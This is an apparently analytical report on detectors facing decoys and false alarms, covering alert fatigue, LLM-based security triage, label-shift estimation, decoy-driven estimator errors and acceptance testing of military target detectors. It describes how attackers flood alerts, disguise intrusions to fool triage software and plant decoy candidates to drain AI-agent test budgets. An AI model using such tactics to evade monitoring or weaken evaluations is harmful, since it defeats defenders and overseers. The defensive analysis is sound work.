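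The controllers often acted before the alert sounded, because they could see the same aircraft on their own screens. The alert was a back-up, so losing trust in it would have done little harm. A reviewer who knows about an object only because the detector reported it has no such back-up. The study compared only five centres, too few to rule out a modest effect. About half the alerts were true, so the study doesn't show how controllers would behave if 94% were false, as in the queue example.

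Rare alerts can also cause concern. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) counted 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months, or about one a day. It warns that controllers could come to disregard frequent false alerts if they sound the same as other alarms. This risk is plausible, but the count did not measure it.

Operators who distrust an alarm may adopt a stricter threshold for acting on it, or they may lose sensitivity. Pilots who check the traffic display after each warning and act only if it shows a conflict have adopted a stricter threshold. Pilots who ignore warnings indiscriminately lose sensitivity because they discard the information in the warnings, as a reviewer does by discarding reports at random.

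None of these experiments tested military image analysts or air-defence crews. Caruso and colleagues mention military surveillance as a field where targets are rare, but the professionals in their collection are radiologists and airport screeners. I found no measurements of the low-prevalence effect in military imagery, radar or sonar in PubMed, an index of medical research. Military research is often published elsewhere, so such measurements may exist.

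It is therefore uncertain how far the civilian figures apply to war. Unlike radiologists looking for tumours, military analysts face an enemy who may make targets look harmless. They may also wait weeks to learn whether a report was right, or never find out, as happened to NATO's pilots in Kosovo. Slow feedback might weaken the shift towards a stricter threshold, but it would also leave analysts unable to correct their mistakes.

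### Alerts on computer networks

Computer security offers a closer parallel to decoys, because intruders can create false alarms on purpose. Axelsson's example of a small network shows that defenders can tolerate few false alarms even before intruders add any. He assumed two attempted break-ins a day, each affecting ten records, so only 20 of the day's million records come from break-ins. He also assumed that one security officer handles the alarms alongside other duties.

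If the records are put in groups of ten, which Axelsson calls events, the network produces 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. The table assumes that the detector catches both and that the officer needs one minute for each alarm.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision | Time to check all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 3 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12 minutes |
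| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1 hour 42 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 16 hours 42 minutes |

Axelsson based his case for the rate in the top row on operators' trust. Drawing on studies of power stations, factories and ships, he thought most operators would lose all faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. He expected this to happen before they ran out of time to check alarms, since the officer could check 102 in less than two hours.

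The air-traffic controllers seem to contradict Axelsson, since nearly half their alerts were false and they did not become slower to respond. But they could also watch the aircraft themselves, while a security officer can't watch 100,000 events a day. Axelsson also acknowledged that nobody had tested operators' tolerance for false alarms in computer security, so his limit of 50% was an informed guess.

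An intruder can push precision far below these figures. Attackers have generated bogus alerts to keep defenders busy and hide a real intrusion among them. Some detectors look for known attack patterns, and harmless traffic containing one will set them off almost every time. Suppose the detector in the top row receives 300 such events. They increase the day's traffic by 0.3%, but raise the number of alarms from three to 303 and cut precision from 67% to 0.7%. The attacker would have to add 30 million events of ordinary traffic to cause as many extra false alarms.

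Unlike a parked decoy, bogus alerts reveal that somebody is attacking. If all 300 look alike, the officer can treat them as one, and an alert that doesn't fit the group will stand out. The attacker can respond by varying the bogus alerts or by making the real intrusion resemble them.

Patient attackers can exploit false alarms without causing any. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an electronic alarm while a building is in normal use, when its guards are accustomed to false alarms. He also notes that some detectors learn what is normal on a network and flag anything unusual. An intruder could gradually train them to accept hostile activity. This would lower the detector's true-positive rate, which a flood of bogus alerts does not change.

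Companies now employ teams in security operations centres to check such alerts. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites an estimate that a typical centre may receive more than 17,000 a week, over 51% of them false, and notes that some studies put the figure at 60–80%. Checking 17,000 alerts a week would occupy about seven full-time analysts at one minute per alert, or about 70 at ten minutes. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) reports that many teams cannot investigate a substantial fraction of the alerts they receive.

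These percentages are hard to interpret. If 51% of 17,000 weekly alerts were false, more than 8,000 would be correct, far more than the number of successful break-ins at any company. Many of those presumably report failed attempts, or several report the same attack. An alert can also correctly report an unusual event that turns out to be harmless, which analysts may or may not call a false alarm. This could help explain why a 2022 study of analysts' views, cited in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), has "99% false positives" in its title.

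### Handing the queue to software

Triage software sorts alerts before a person sees them. *CORTEX* (2025) describes an earlier system that learned from analysts' past decisions which alerts to close as harmless and which to escalate as serious. It reports that earlier triage systems considerably reduced analysts' work while wrongly dismissing few real attacks. The paper's own system divides the investigation among several language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which use other software to collect evidence.

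Triage software is another detector, with its own true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose it forwards 90% of the correct reports and 10% of the false alarms in the queue example. The table shows what reaches the reviewer, who can still check 60 reports an hour and picks at random when more than that arrive.

| | Reports reaching the reviewer per hour | Real targets among them | Real targets checked |
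|---|---|---|---|
| No triage | 300 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Triage | 44 | 16 | 16 |
| Triage, five times as many fakes | 157 | 16 | 6 |
| Triage, half the false alarms pass | 157 | 16 | 6 |

In the second row, triage removes the bottleneck. The reviewer sees more than four times as many real targets, and precision rises from 6% to 36%, which should also reduce the problems of rarity and distrust, but the software dismisses nearly two real targets an hour.

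The enemy can bring the bottleneck back by sending five times as many fakes, or by making fakes that get past the triage software half the time instead of one time in ten. The software may also have a high false-positive rate without any effort by the enemy. Every false alarm in the queue has already gotten past one detector, so many will get past the triage software too if it relies on the same features.

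Attackers can also make real intrusions look harmless, just as a missile can hide its warhead in a balloon. *Cutting the Fuse* explains that some intruders use only a system's own legitimate commands. Older tools that rank alerts by statistics, such as how often an event occurs, work poorly against these intrusions because they resemble normal activity.

Language models also take time and money to run. *Information-Dense Reasoning* notes that cloud-hosted models can respond too slowly for urgent incidents, and that their cost rises with the number of alerts. A flood of false alerts would therefore use up the defender's computing budget before it reached an analyst. The paper proposes shorter chains of reasoning to reduce both delay and cost.

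It is unclear how well triage works in practice. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu and Ozawa, 2026) reviewed 119 publications from 2015 to 2026 and found persistent gaps in testing under working conditions, resistance to deliberate attack, and evidence that a system that works on one network will work on another. A low error rate on past alerts is therefore weak evidence of how the software will handle alerts that an attacker has designed to fool it.

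*REFINE* (2026) points out that the criteria for a serious alert keep changing and that managers and analysts disagree about them, while most triage software applies fixed rules. It also cites a 2025 study which found that analysts use language models mainly to understand alerts and make the decisions themselves. This speeds up each check, but a person still has to do it. If it halved the time per check, the reviewer in the example could handle 120 reports an hour, still far short of 300.

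*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) emphasizes that a missed attack and a needless investigation have different costs. If a check costs $1 and a missed break-in costs $1 million, the software should close an alert unseen only if the chance that it is real is below one in a million. Few alerts would meet that standard, so the queue would remain. But once the queue is full, each one-minute check displaces another, so the reviewer's wage for that minute understates the cost of the check. The better policy is then to send the reviewer the 60 most suspicious alerts each hour, whatever the probability that they are real.

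People could check the software by sampling the reports it has closed. In the second row of the table, it closes about 256 an hour, of which 0.7% are real. The reviewer has time for about 15 an hour, so would come across a real target roughly once every nine hours. Targets would be even rarer than in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, where searchers missed 30% of them. Software that learns from analysts' past decisions may also repeat such misses, because its training data labels the alerts they wrongly dismissed as harmless.

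## Estimating the share of fakes from the detector's own reports

To set the best threshold, a defender needs to know how many of the objects are fake, and intelligence reports rarely contain that number. The defender may be able to work it out from the detector's own output. If a detector usually reports half of the objects it scans as targets and then reports only a quarter, the enemy has probably put out more fakes, and a defender who knows the detector's error rates can calculate how many.

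### The estimator

Some of the detector's reports come from real targets and the rest from fakes, so

share reported as targets = prevalence × true-positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Rearranging this gives the estimator:

prevalence = (share reported as targets − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector that reports 90% of real targets and 10% of fakes reports 26% of all the objects it scans. The prevalence of real targets is then (26 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 20%, which means four fakes per real target, and precision is 69%. If a wasted shot does as much harm as a real hit does good, the defender should fire only at objects whose score is at least four times as likely for a real target as for a fake. In the bell-curve model, this stricter threshold raises precision to 85% and lowers the share of real targets reported from 90%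 to 77%.

The method is attractive because nobody has to find out which objects were real. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, trace it to a 1966 paper in epidemiology, where the problem is to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The estimate is rough when the detector has scanned few objects. With 100 objects, chance alone could put it between about 9% and 31%, and with 1,000 between about 17% and 23%. A poor detector widens the range because its two rates are closer together. With rates of 60% and 40%, the range would be about 5% to 35% even with 1,000 objects. If the two rates are equal, the estimator divides by zero, and the reports contain no information about the mix.

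Testers also measure the error rates on a limited number of objects, so the rates are uncertain. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, convert the uncertainty in each rate into limits on the share of each class. For example, tests might put the true-positive rate between 85% and 95% and the false-positive rate between 8% and 12%. If the detector then reports 26% of objects as targets, real targets make up between 17% and 23% of the objects. This range does not allow for chance variation in the 26%.

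With several kinds of object, the single equation becomes a set of equations, one for each label the detector can assign. To solve them, the defender needs at least as many labels as there are kinds of object. If the detector's only labels are "target" and "not a target", the defender can't tell how many of the fakes are old decoys and how many are new ones.

### Two machine-learning versions

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) proposes a method for detectors that give each object a probability of being real. The method takes the share of real objects in the training data as its first estimate, uses Bayes' rule to adjust each object's probability to that estimate, and averages the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate. It repeats the last two steps until the estimate stops changing.

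For example, a detector trained on equal numbers of real targets and fakes might give 260 of 1,000 objects a 90% probability of being real and the other 740 a 10% probability. The average is 31%. If prevalence is 31%, the 90% scores should be 80% and the 10% scores should be 5%, which lowers the average to 24%. Further rounds give 22% and 21%, and the estimate settles at 20%. This matches the simple estimator because the detector gave only two scores. When the scores vary more, the iterative method can use the extra information.

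Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data, using a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, the iterative method gave 14.7% on average and the simple estimator 18.1%. The second figure is suspiciously close to the uncorrected result, because a network that was right about 90% of the time would have assigned roughly 18% of the objects to that class. A likely reason the correction had so little effect is that Saerens and colleagues had measured the network's error rates on its own training examples, where networks usually make fewer mistakes than on new data. An army that took its detector's false-positive rate from the manufacturer's training images could make the same error.

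At a true share of 10%, adjusting the network using even these rough estimates raised its accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% with the iterative method and 93.1% with the simple one. Accuracy was 94% when Saerens and colleagues supplied the true share. On three sets of medical data with a true share of 20%, the iterative estimates ranged from 18% to 25% and the simple ones from 22% to 31%.

Lipton and colleagues use the simple estimator, but measure the error rates on examples held back from training. Their method doesn't need accurate probabilities and works even with a poor detector, as long as its error rates are known. It is designed for what they call "label shift", in which the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same as before. During an outbreak, for instance, more patients have pneumonia, but it looks the same on an X-ray. The method also requires that the training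 data include every kind of object found in the field, and that the detector's reports differ from one kind to another.

Both papers include a test for whether the mix has changed, because an unnecessary adjustment can slightly reduce accuracy. Saerens and colleagues' test detected a change in every run in which the share differed from the training data by ten percentage points or more, and gave no false alarms. Lipton and colleagues compare the detector's outputs in the field with its outputs on the held-back examples. A difference shows that the proportions have changed, but only if appearances are known to have stayed the same, because a change in appearances could also cause it.

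### When the mix keeps changing

Lipton and colleagues point out that a defender who pools reports from several days gets a more precise estimate but notices changes later. Suppose a detector scans 100 objects a day, prevalence has been 20%, and the enemy then adds enough decoys to halve it. After three days, an estimate based on the last ten days will still average 17%. An estimate based on one day reflects the change at once, but chance can move it by about ten points in either direction.

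*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that most methods need a batch of field data and do not handle proportions that change continuously. Several recent methods do handle such changes. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, revise the estimate after every object and report better results than earlier methods on two standard image collections. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) also tracks changing proportions.

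Proportions can also differ from place to place. In the street photographs that Li and colleagues used, trailers made up 0.15% of the larger objects in Singapore and 3.8% in Boston. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets the share of a class depend on something the user can observe, such as a patient's age. An army could use the same idea to estimate the share of fakes separately for each sector of the front.

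These methods would help against an enemy who varies only the number of decoys, but they all assume that some part of each object's appearance stays the same within its class. That assumption may fail even without an enemy, as it did for Huang and colleagues' detector of economic announcements, whose true-positive rate differed between sets of dates.

### How a better decoy misleads the estimator

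Suppose a scene contains 100 real targets and 900 decoys of a new type, which the detector reports as targets 30% of the time. It flags 90 of the real targets and 270 of the decoys, or 36% of all objects. A defender who still assumes a false-positive rate of 10% estimates prevalence at (36 − 10) / (90 − 10), or about 33%, and precision at about 81%. The true prevalence is 10% and the true precision is 25%.

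The estimate also leads the defender to move the threshold in the wrong direction. Suppose the defender had been facing 900 old decoys and had correctly set a strict threshold for nine fakes per real target. In the bell-curve model, keeping that threshold against the new decoys would hit 66 real targets and 75 decoys. But the estimate is now only about two fakes per real target, and a defender who relaxes the threshold to match hits 84 real targets and 188 decoys.

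The error arises because the estimator counts the extra reports as detections of real targets. For example, if a quarter of the 900 decoys are perfect copies and the rest are the old type, the average false-positive rate is again 30%. The estimate of 32.5% is exactly what the defender would get by counting the 225 perfect copies as real.

Scanning more objects doesn't correct this, and it can make a defender more confident in a wrong estimate. Li and colleagues showed a similar effect using artificial data with five overlapping classes. Their method gave each object a set of possible labels designed to include the right one at least 90% of the time. They broke the label-shift assumption by making the objects within each class more varied. With 50 samples, wide safety margins kept the success rate at 91–92%, but with 100,000 the margins shrank and the rate fell to about 88%.

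A defender can look for signs that the assumption has failed. Lipton and colleagues suggest mixing the training examples in the estimated proportions and checking whether the result resembles the field data. It is simpler to estimate prevalence at two different thresholds and compare the results. If all 900 decoys are moderately better than the old ones, the estimate is 33% at the original threshold but about 16% at a much stricter one, set at the peak of the real targets' curve. The defender can tell from this disagreement that the assumed error rates are wrong.

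If the improvement comes from perfect copies, however, both thresholds give 33%, and no test using the same sensor can reveal the mistake. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states more generally that the type of change is usually difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data.

An enemy can lower prevalence and improve the decoys without changing the share of objects the detector reports. In the earlier scene, prevalence was 20% and the detector reported 26% of objects. If the enemy halves prevalence to 10% and uses decoys that fool the detector 19% of the time, the detector still reports 26%. The estimate stays at 20%, while precision falls from 69% to about 35%. Camouflage on real targets makes the estimate too low instead. If paint halves the true-positive rate in the original scene, the detector reports 17% of objects and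 the estimate drops to 9%, although prevalence is still 20%.

Some research allows for objects that fit none of the known classes. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves that estimates like Saerens and colleagues' remain reliable if such objects make up a very small share of the field data, but in the example they make up 90%. Lecestre leaves the harder case, in which an adversary chooses the unfamiliar objects, for future work. The method in *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) tolerates corruption in some training data sources, which is a different problem from new decoys in the field.

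Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial classification* that when an adversary alters objects, error rates from clean training data can't be used as they stand. They instead simulate many possible adversaries with different aims and costs, and count how often each alteration would be worthwhile. Their adversary disguises malicious items as innocent ones, the reverse of a decoy, but the idea also applies to decoys. A defender who thought the old and new false-positive rates equally likely would put precision at about 53%, midway between 81% and 25%. This is safer than assuming 81%, but it depends on how well the defender can guess what the enemy has built.

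### Checking the estimate

The defender can find the error only with evidence that the new decoys don't distort in the same way. The table shows what three checks would find in the example with 100 real targets and 900 better decoys. The results hold if the second sensor keeps its rates of 90% and 10% against the new decoys, and if inspections and strike results are always right.

| Check | Sample | Expected if prevalence were 33% | Expected at the true 10% |
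|---|---|---|---|
| Second sensor | 200 objects | 72 reports | 36 reports |
| Close inspection | 50 objects chosen at random | 16 real | 5 real |
| Results of past strikes | 20 strikes on reported objects | 16 real | 5 real |

Small samples are enough because the estimate is so far out. A subtler improvement in the decoys would take many more.

A second sensor is the fastest check, since one aircraft can carry both and compare their reports during the flight. At the prices quoted for Ukraine, a thermal camera adds roughly $2,000 to a $400 drone, but only some drones would need one. The check works until the enemy adds heat sources to its decoys, which makers on both sides of that war already offer. Both sensors may then give the same wrong estimate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) shows how a defender can weigh the price of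 a new sensor against its benefit after the attacker has adapted to it, which is more realistic than judging the sensor against today's decoys.

Close inspection is slower but harder to fool. If a reconnaissance drone needs ten minutes for each object, 50 objects take more than eight hours, and the enemy may shoot the drone down. The defender has to choose the objects at random from everything the detector scanned, because inspecting only those near a road could give the wrong share of fakes. It might have done so in Kosovo, where the Yugoslavs put many decoys away from the main roads.

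Discovering that the false-positive rate is wrong takes much less work than measuring the new one. The 50 inspected objects would include about 45 decoys, enough to put the rate between roughly 17% and 43%. Narrowing that range to 25–35% would take about 320 decoys, or some 60 hours of inspection. The defender might do better to tighten the threshold immediately and measure the rate later.

The defender can use strike results without firing extra shots. These results cover only objects that the detector reported, so they can reveal low precision but not how many real targets the detector missed. They are also often wrong, as in Kosovo. If assessors confirmed 90% of strikes on real targets and 60% of strikes on decoys, as assumed in the Kosovo example, they would confirm about 68% of all strikes here. That is much closer to the expected 81% than to the true 25%, so the defender may see little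 reason to worry. NATO's main assessment also took nine weeks.

The enemy may change the mix of decoys and real targets again before a slow check is finished. If a check takes two days and the enemy changes the mix every five, the defender has a current estimate for only three days in five. Crews can change the number of decoys within minutes by setting up flat-packed ones, and the decoy share of Russia's large drone attacks changed considerably within December 2025. A new decoy design takes longer to develop and build, so a false-positive rate measured for one type of decoy should remain useful for longer than an estimate of the decoy share. The difference will be smaller if the enemy already has a better type in storage.

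### A threshold for the worst plausible mix

A defender who can't check the estimate in time can choose a fixed threshold that would still work against the worst mix the enemy could plausibly present. Saerens and colleagues mention the classical version, the min-max criterion, which uses the best threshold for the least favourable mix.

The result depends on what the defender is trying to limit. If it is the share of wrong verdicts, the least favourable mix for the example detector is half real and half fake, and the min-max threshold is the original one, which is 90% accurate for every mix. But the first example in this report showed that a detector with 90% accuracy can have a precision of only 8%, so the defender should instead count the gains and losses from the whole scene.

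The table does this for 100 real targets, with one point for each real target hit and minus one for each shot at a fake. The "better" decoys are the new type, with a false-positive rate of 30% at the original threshold.

| Threshold set for | Score against 100 old decoys | Score against 900 old decoys | Score against 900 better decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 old decoys | 80 | 0 | −180 |
| 900 old decoys | 65 | 52 | −9 |
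| 900 better decoys | 37 | 36 | 22 |

A defender who prepares for 900 better decoys scores at least 22 in all three cases, but loses much of the achievable score when decoys are few. Against 100 old decoys, the detector reports only 38 of 100 real targets at the strict threshold, compared with 90 at the best threshold, and the score falls by more than half. The enemy therefore gets much of the benefit of 900 better decoys without building them, as long as the defender believes they might exist.

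The middle threshold is a reasonable compromise if the defender doubts that the better decoys exist. It loses 15 points when there are only 100 old decoys and avoids losing 52 when there are 900. A defender protecting a city would need a different table, because a missed warhead does far more harm than a wasted interceptor. For that defender, the worst mix might be the one with the most real threats.

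Choosing a threshold this way does not require predicting the enemy's next move. *Extreme classification* (2026) proves a related result for a classifier facing an adversary who knows its decision rule and chooses the next object's class. Such an adversary makes the task at least as hard as any fixed mix of classes does, so an accuracy guaranteed against the adversary also holds when the mix is fixed but unknown.

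A fixed threshold has another weakness. If the enemy learns it, decoy makers know how good a decoy has to be. In Dritsoula and colleagues' model, the defender does best by choosing at random among several thresholds, so that the attacker can't design an attack to fall just on the safe side of one. Their attacker wants to avoid detection, while a decoy is meant to attract it, but random thresholds could also make it harder to design the cheapest decoy that works.

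The defender can also combine the estimator with a cautious threshold. If the share of objects reported rises, there may be more real targets or better decoys, so the defender should relax the threshold only after inspecting a random sample. If the share falls, the usual cause is more poor fakes, and it is sensible to tighten the threshold immediately. But new camouflage on the real targets could also cause the fall, and a stricter threshold would then miss even more of them, so the defender should also inspect some unreported objects.

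## Acceptance tests when the enemy sets the share of fakes

Both the estimator and the cautious threshold depend on correct measurements of the detector's error rates. An army usually gets these rates from an acceptance test, which a detector must pass before the army buys it. If the test is badly worded in the contract, the army can accept a poor detector and reject a good one, even when the testers make no mistakes.

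### What a promise of 90% precision certifies

Suppose a contract requires 90% of a detector's reports to be correct, and two makers test their detectors on different ranges.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 2% |
| Objects on the test range | 80 real, 20 fake | 10 real, 100 fake |
| Correct reports | 72 | 9 |
| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
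| Precision on the range | 90% | 82% |
| Result | pass | fail |
| Precision with nine fakes per real target | 20% | 83% |

Detector A passes only because its range had few fakes. Testing both detectors on the same range would make the comparison fair, but their precision figures would still apply only to that range's mix of objects, and the enemy can change the mix after the test.

A contract can still specify precision if it also states how many decoys of each kind there are per real target. For example, if a detector reports 90% of real targets and there are ten decoys of a given kind per real target, 90% precision requires a false-positive rate of 1% for that kind. It is simpler to specify that false-positive rate in the contract.

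### A separate rate for each kind of object

A better contract sets a minimum true-positive rate for each type of target and a maximum false-positive rate for each kind of decoy and clutter. The detector must meet all of them at the same threshold. Otherwise the maker could use a lenient threshold to find the targets and a strict one to reject the decoys.

The buyer can then calculate the results for any mix of objects. If the defender fires once at every report,

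wasted shots per real target = the sum, over all kinds, of (number of that kind per real target × its false-positive rate)

precision = true-positive rate / (true-positive rate + wasted shots per real target)

Wasted shots rise linearly with the number of fakes per real target, at a slope equal to the false-positive rate, while precision falls along a curve. The table gives values of both for a true-positive rate of 90% and a single kind of fake, with wasted shots counted per 100 real targets.

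| Fakes per real target | Precision at 5% false positives | Wasted shots | Precision at 1% | Wasted shots | Precision at 0.1% | Wasted shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5 | 99% | 1 | 99.9% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 64% | 50 | 90% | 10 | 99% | 1 |
| 100 | 15% | 500 | 47% | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 5,000 | 8% | 1,000 | 47% | 100 |

Whether a precision of 47% is good enough depends on how much the weapon costs. At that precision, about one shot is wasted per real target, which is a small loss with a $400 drone but a large one with a $3 million missile.

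A single limit for all types of fakes would hide the weakness the enemy is most likely to exploit. In the next example, the detector reports 90% of real launchers, and each launcher stands among 20 other objects. The enemy then replaces its plywood decoys with heated inflatable ones.

| Kind of object | False-positive rate | Number per launcher | Wasted shots per 100 launchers | Number after the change | Wasted shots after the change |
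|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plywood decoy | 1% | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Heated inflatable | 20% | 2 | 40 | 8 | 160 |
| Civilian lorry | 0.5% | 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| All | | 20 | 52 | 20 | 166 |

Precision falls from 63% to 35%. Before the change, the average false-positive rate was 2.6%, so the detector would have met an overall limit of 3%. A separate limit for heated inflatables would have exposed the problem before the purchase. Civilian lorries need a much lower limit of their own, because the six shots at them would kill people.

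Some false alarms come from shadows, bushes or bare rock, which nobody can count in advance. The contract can limit the number of these false alarms per square kilometre searched, the measure Jacques used for search munitions.

Measuring the rates for real targets and fakes separately also makes testing cheaper. Testers who copied a field with 100 fakes per real target would need 10,000 fakes to test the detector on 100 real targets. If they measure the rates separately, they can choose how many real targets and how many fakes to use based on how accurately they want to measure each rate.

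This works only if the rates stay the same when the mix changes. They may change if the detector compares each object with its neighbours, and they probably will if a person makes the final decision, because people become less willing to report targets when targets are rare. Testers should therefore test the operator and detector together with several proportions of real targets, including a very low one.

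### How many trials a guarantee needs

Even if a detector raises no false alarms in a test, its false-positive rate may not be zero. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, includes the standard rule for a test without a single failure. For 95% confidence, the upper limit on the false-positive rate is the value that satisfies

(1 − false-positive rate)^(number of trials) = 5%

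If a detector raises no false alarms in 300 decoy trials, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate for decoys is about 1%. A detector with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of that result.

With 100 fakes per real target and a true-positive rate of 90%, a 1% limit on the false-positive rate guarantees a precision of only about 47%. Guaranteeing 90% precision requires a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, and demonstrating that rate takes 2,995 trials without a false alarm.

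| Fakes per real target | Highest false-positive rate for 90% precision | Trials without a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 10 | 1% | 299 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of trials is roughly 30 times the number of fakes per real target. At ten minutes each, 2,995 trials take about 500 hours.

These figures are based on a known true-positive rate, but testers have to measure that too. If the detector finds 90 of 100 real targets, its actual rate could be as low as 82%. Allowing for uncertainty in both the true-positive and false-positive rates raises the required number of decoy trials from 2,995 to about 4,000.

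A test that allows no false alarms can also reject good detectors. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would pass the 2,995 trials only 5% of the time, and a detector would need a rate of about one in 28,000 to have a 90% chance of passing. A test of about 10,500 trials could allow up to five false alarms and give the same guarantee. A detector with a rate of one in 3,300 would then pass 90% of the time. The buyer has to decide whether the extra trials cost less than rejecting a good detector.

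Simulation can supply thousands of trials cheaply, but those trials measure how often the detector mistakes simulated decoys, rather than real ones, for targets. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that artificial data may lack patterns that a model relies on in the real world. Testers would have to show that the detector scores simulated and real decoys alike before counting simulated trials towards the 2,995.

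### Why copies of one decoy are not independent trials

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the test decoys are a random sample of those the detector will face. Testers can easily break both assumptions by buying one decoy and filming it 300 times. Singh similarly notes that in robot tests, extra video frames or linked actions do not count as extra independent trials.

Suppose one decoy design in 20 always fools the detector and the other 19 never do, so the average false-positive rate across designs is 5%. Testers who pick one design at random and try 300 copies of it have a 95% chance of seeing no false alarms, which would lead them to conclude that the rate is below 1%. If they picked a design at random for each trial instead, they would have about a one in five million chance of seeing no false alarms.

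Testers need 59 randomly chosen designs to show that no more than 5% of designs fool the detector in this way, and 299 to show that no more than 1% do. Repeated trials of one design can still show how often that design works, as long as the distance, viewing angle and weather vary as they would in the field.

Real decoys are less extreme, and results for the same design are usually only partly alike. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this:

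effective number of trials = trials / (1 + (trials per design − 1) × correlation)

If 300 trials are spread evenly over ten designs and results for the same design have a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to about 44 independent trials. A test with no false alarms would then limit the false-alarm rate to 6.6%, instead of the 1% that 300 independent trials would give. With 100 fakes per real target, the guaranteed precision would fall from 47% to 12%. Spreading the same 300 trials over more designs would give a better guarantee.

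### Decoys that use up the test budget

An enemy may also be able to weaken the test itself. Singh studies an evaluator who has a fixed number of trials to investigate a list of "candidates", which are suspected ways to tamper with a robot or AI agent. Some candidates are real threats, and others are decoys that cause faults slightly more often than normal, but not often enough for the evaluator to notice the difference.

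If the evaluator divides the trials equally, each decoy takes trials away from the real threats. With a budget of B trials, k real threats and enough decoys to make m candidates in all, each real threat gets B/m trials instead of B/k. Singh's theorem gives the room a decoy has to hide:

largest hidden excess = (1 − normal fault rate) × (1 − (permitted error / m)^(m/B))

The permitted error is the total chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous candidate. If a decoy's fault rate exceeds the normal rate by less than the permitted error, a test designed to rule out that decoy's own rate cannot clear it, even if it causes no faults in any trial. The evaluator is also unlikely to find clear evidence against it.

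Singh's example has 40 trials, a normal fault rate of 22.5% and a permitted error of 5%. With two candidates, each gets 20 trials, and a record without faults can rule out only fault rates above about 36%. With eight candidates, each gets five trials, and that threshold rises to about 72%. In Singh's recorded data, two kinds of tampering caused faults in 20 of 20 and 18 of 20 trials. Both stand out clearly with 20 trials each, but with five trials each, neither could meet the same standard even if all five trials had faults.

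The last result is partly due to Singh's standard, which compares a confidence interval with the 72% limit. Singh points out that five faults in five trials would still be strong evidence of a problem under a simpler test, because that outcome would occur less than 0.1% of the time at the normal rate.

The theorem also assumes that the budget is fixed, that the evaluator divides it equally, and that the attacker can get candidates onto the list. A test designed to rule out a higher fault rate might clear the same decoy quickly. Singh did not carry out the planned experiment with robots, so the result is purely mathematical.

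Singh's decoys waste trials before the system enters service and leave the evaluator less certain about the real threats, but they do not change the share of real targets in the field. Battlefield decoys instead waste shots once the detector is in service, and the enemy can use them without access to the test.

An enemy could still use the same trick against an acceptance test if the army tests every decoy design it sees. Suppose the army has 3,000 trials. With ten designs, each gets 300 trials, and if there are no false alarms, the army can put an upper limit of about 1% on each design's false-alarm rate. If the enemy displays 20 more designs that it never intends to use in large numbers, each design gets only 100 trials and the limit rises to about 3%. With 100 fakes of one design per real target, the guaranteed precision then falls from 47% to 23%.

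The army can avoid most of this loss by giving more trials to the designs it expects to meet most often or that look most convincing. Singh also allows unequal shares, as long as every required category gets some trials. If the trials run out before a design has met its limit, the report should list that design as unresolved rather than passed.

### What American guidance requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive on weapons that can select targets, requires testing to give sufficient confidence that these weapons will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its glossary lists "jamming, spoofing, decoys" among the causes of failure.

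The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive said that testing would "ensure" that weapons worked against adaptive adversaries. Scharre (2023) calls the new wording "a softer requirement". It is also closer to what testing can show, since even 2,995 trials without a false alarm give confidence rather than certainty. The directive does not define how much confidence is enough or how many decoys are realistic.

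The directive requires a new senior review when a modified weapon faces "expected adversarial countermeasures" that differ substantially from those already considered. It is unclear whether ten times as many of the same decoys would count as a substantial difference. If the weapon has not changed, the directive relies on monitoring to show when changes in the weapon's surroundings call for more tests.

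The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI, or testing under realistic conditions of use. It requires test strategies to include "model metrics such as accuracy, precision, and recall" (recall is the true-positive rate). It defines precision correctly but doesn't tell testers to report the mix of objects it was measured on. Its procedures don't mention decoys or the share of real targets, but they do require tests of "evasion", which the manual defines broadly enough to include decoys.

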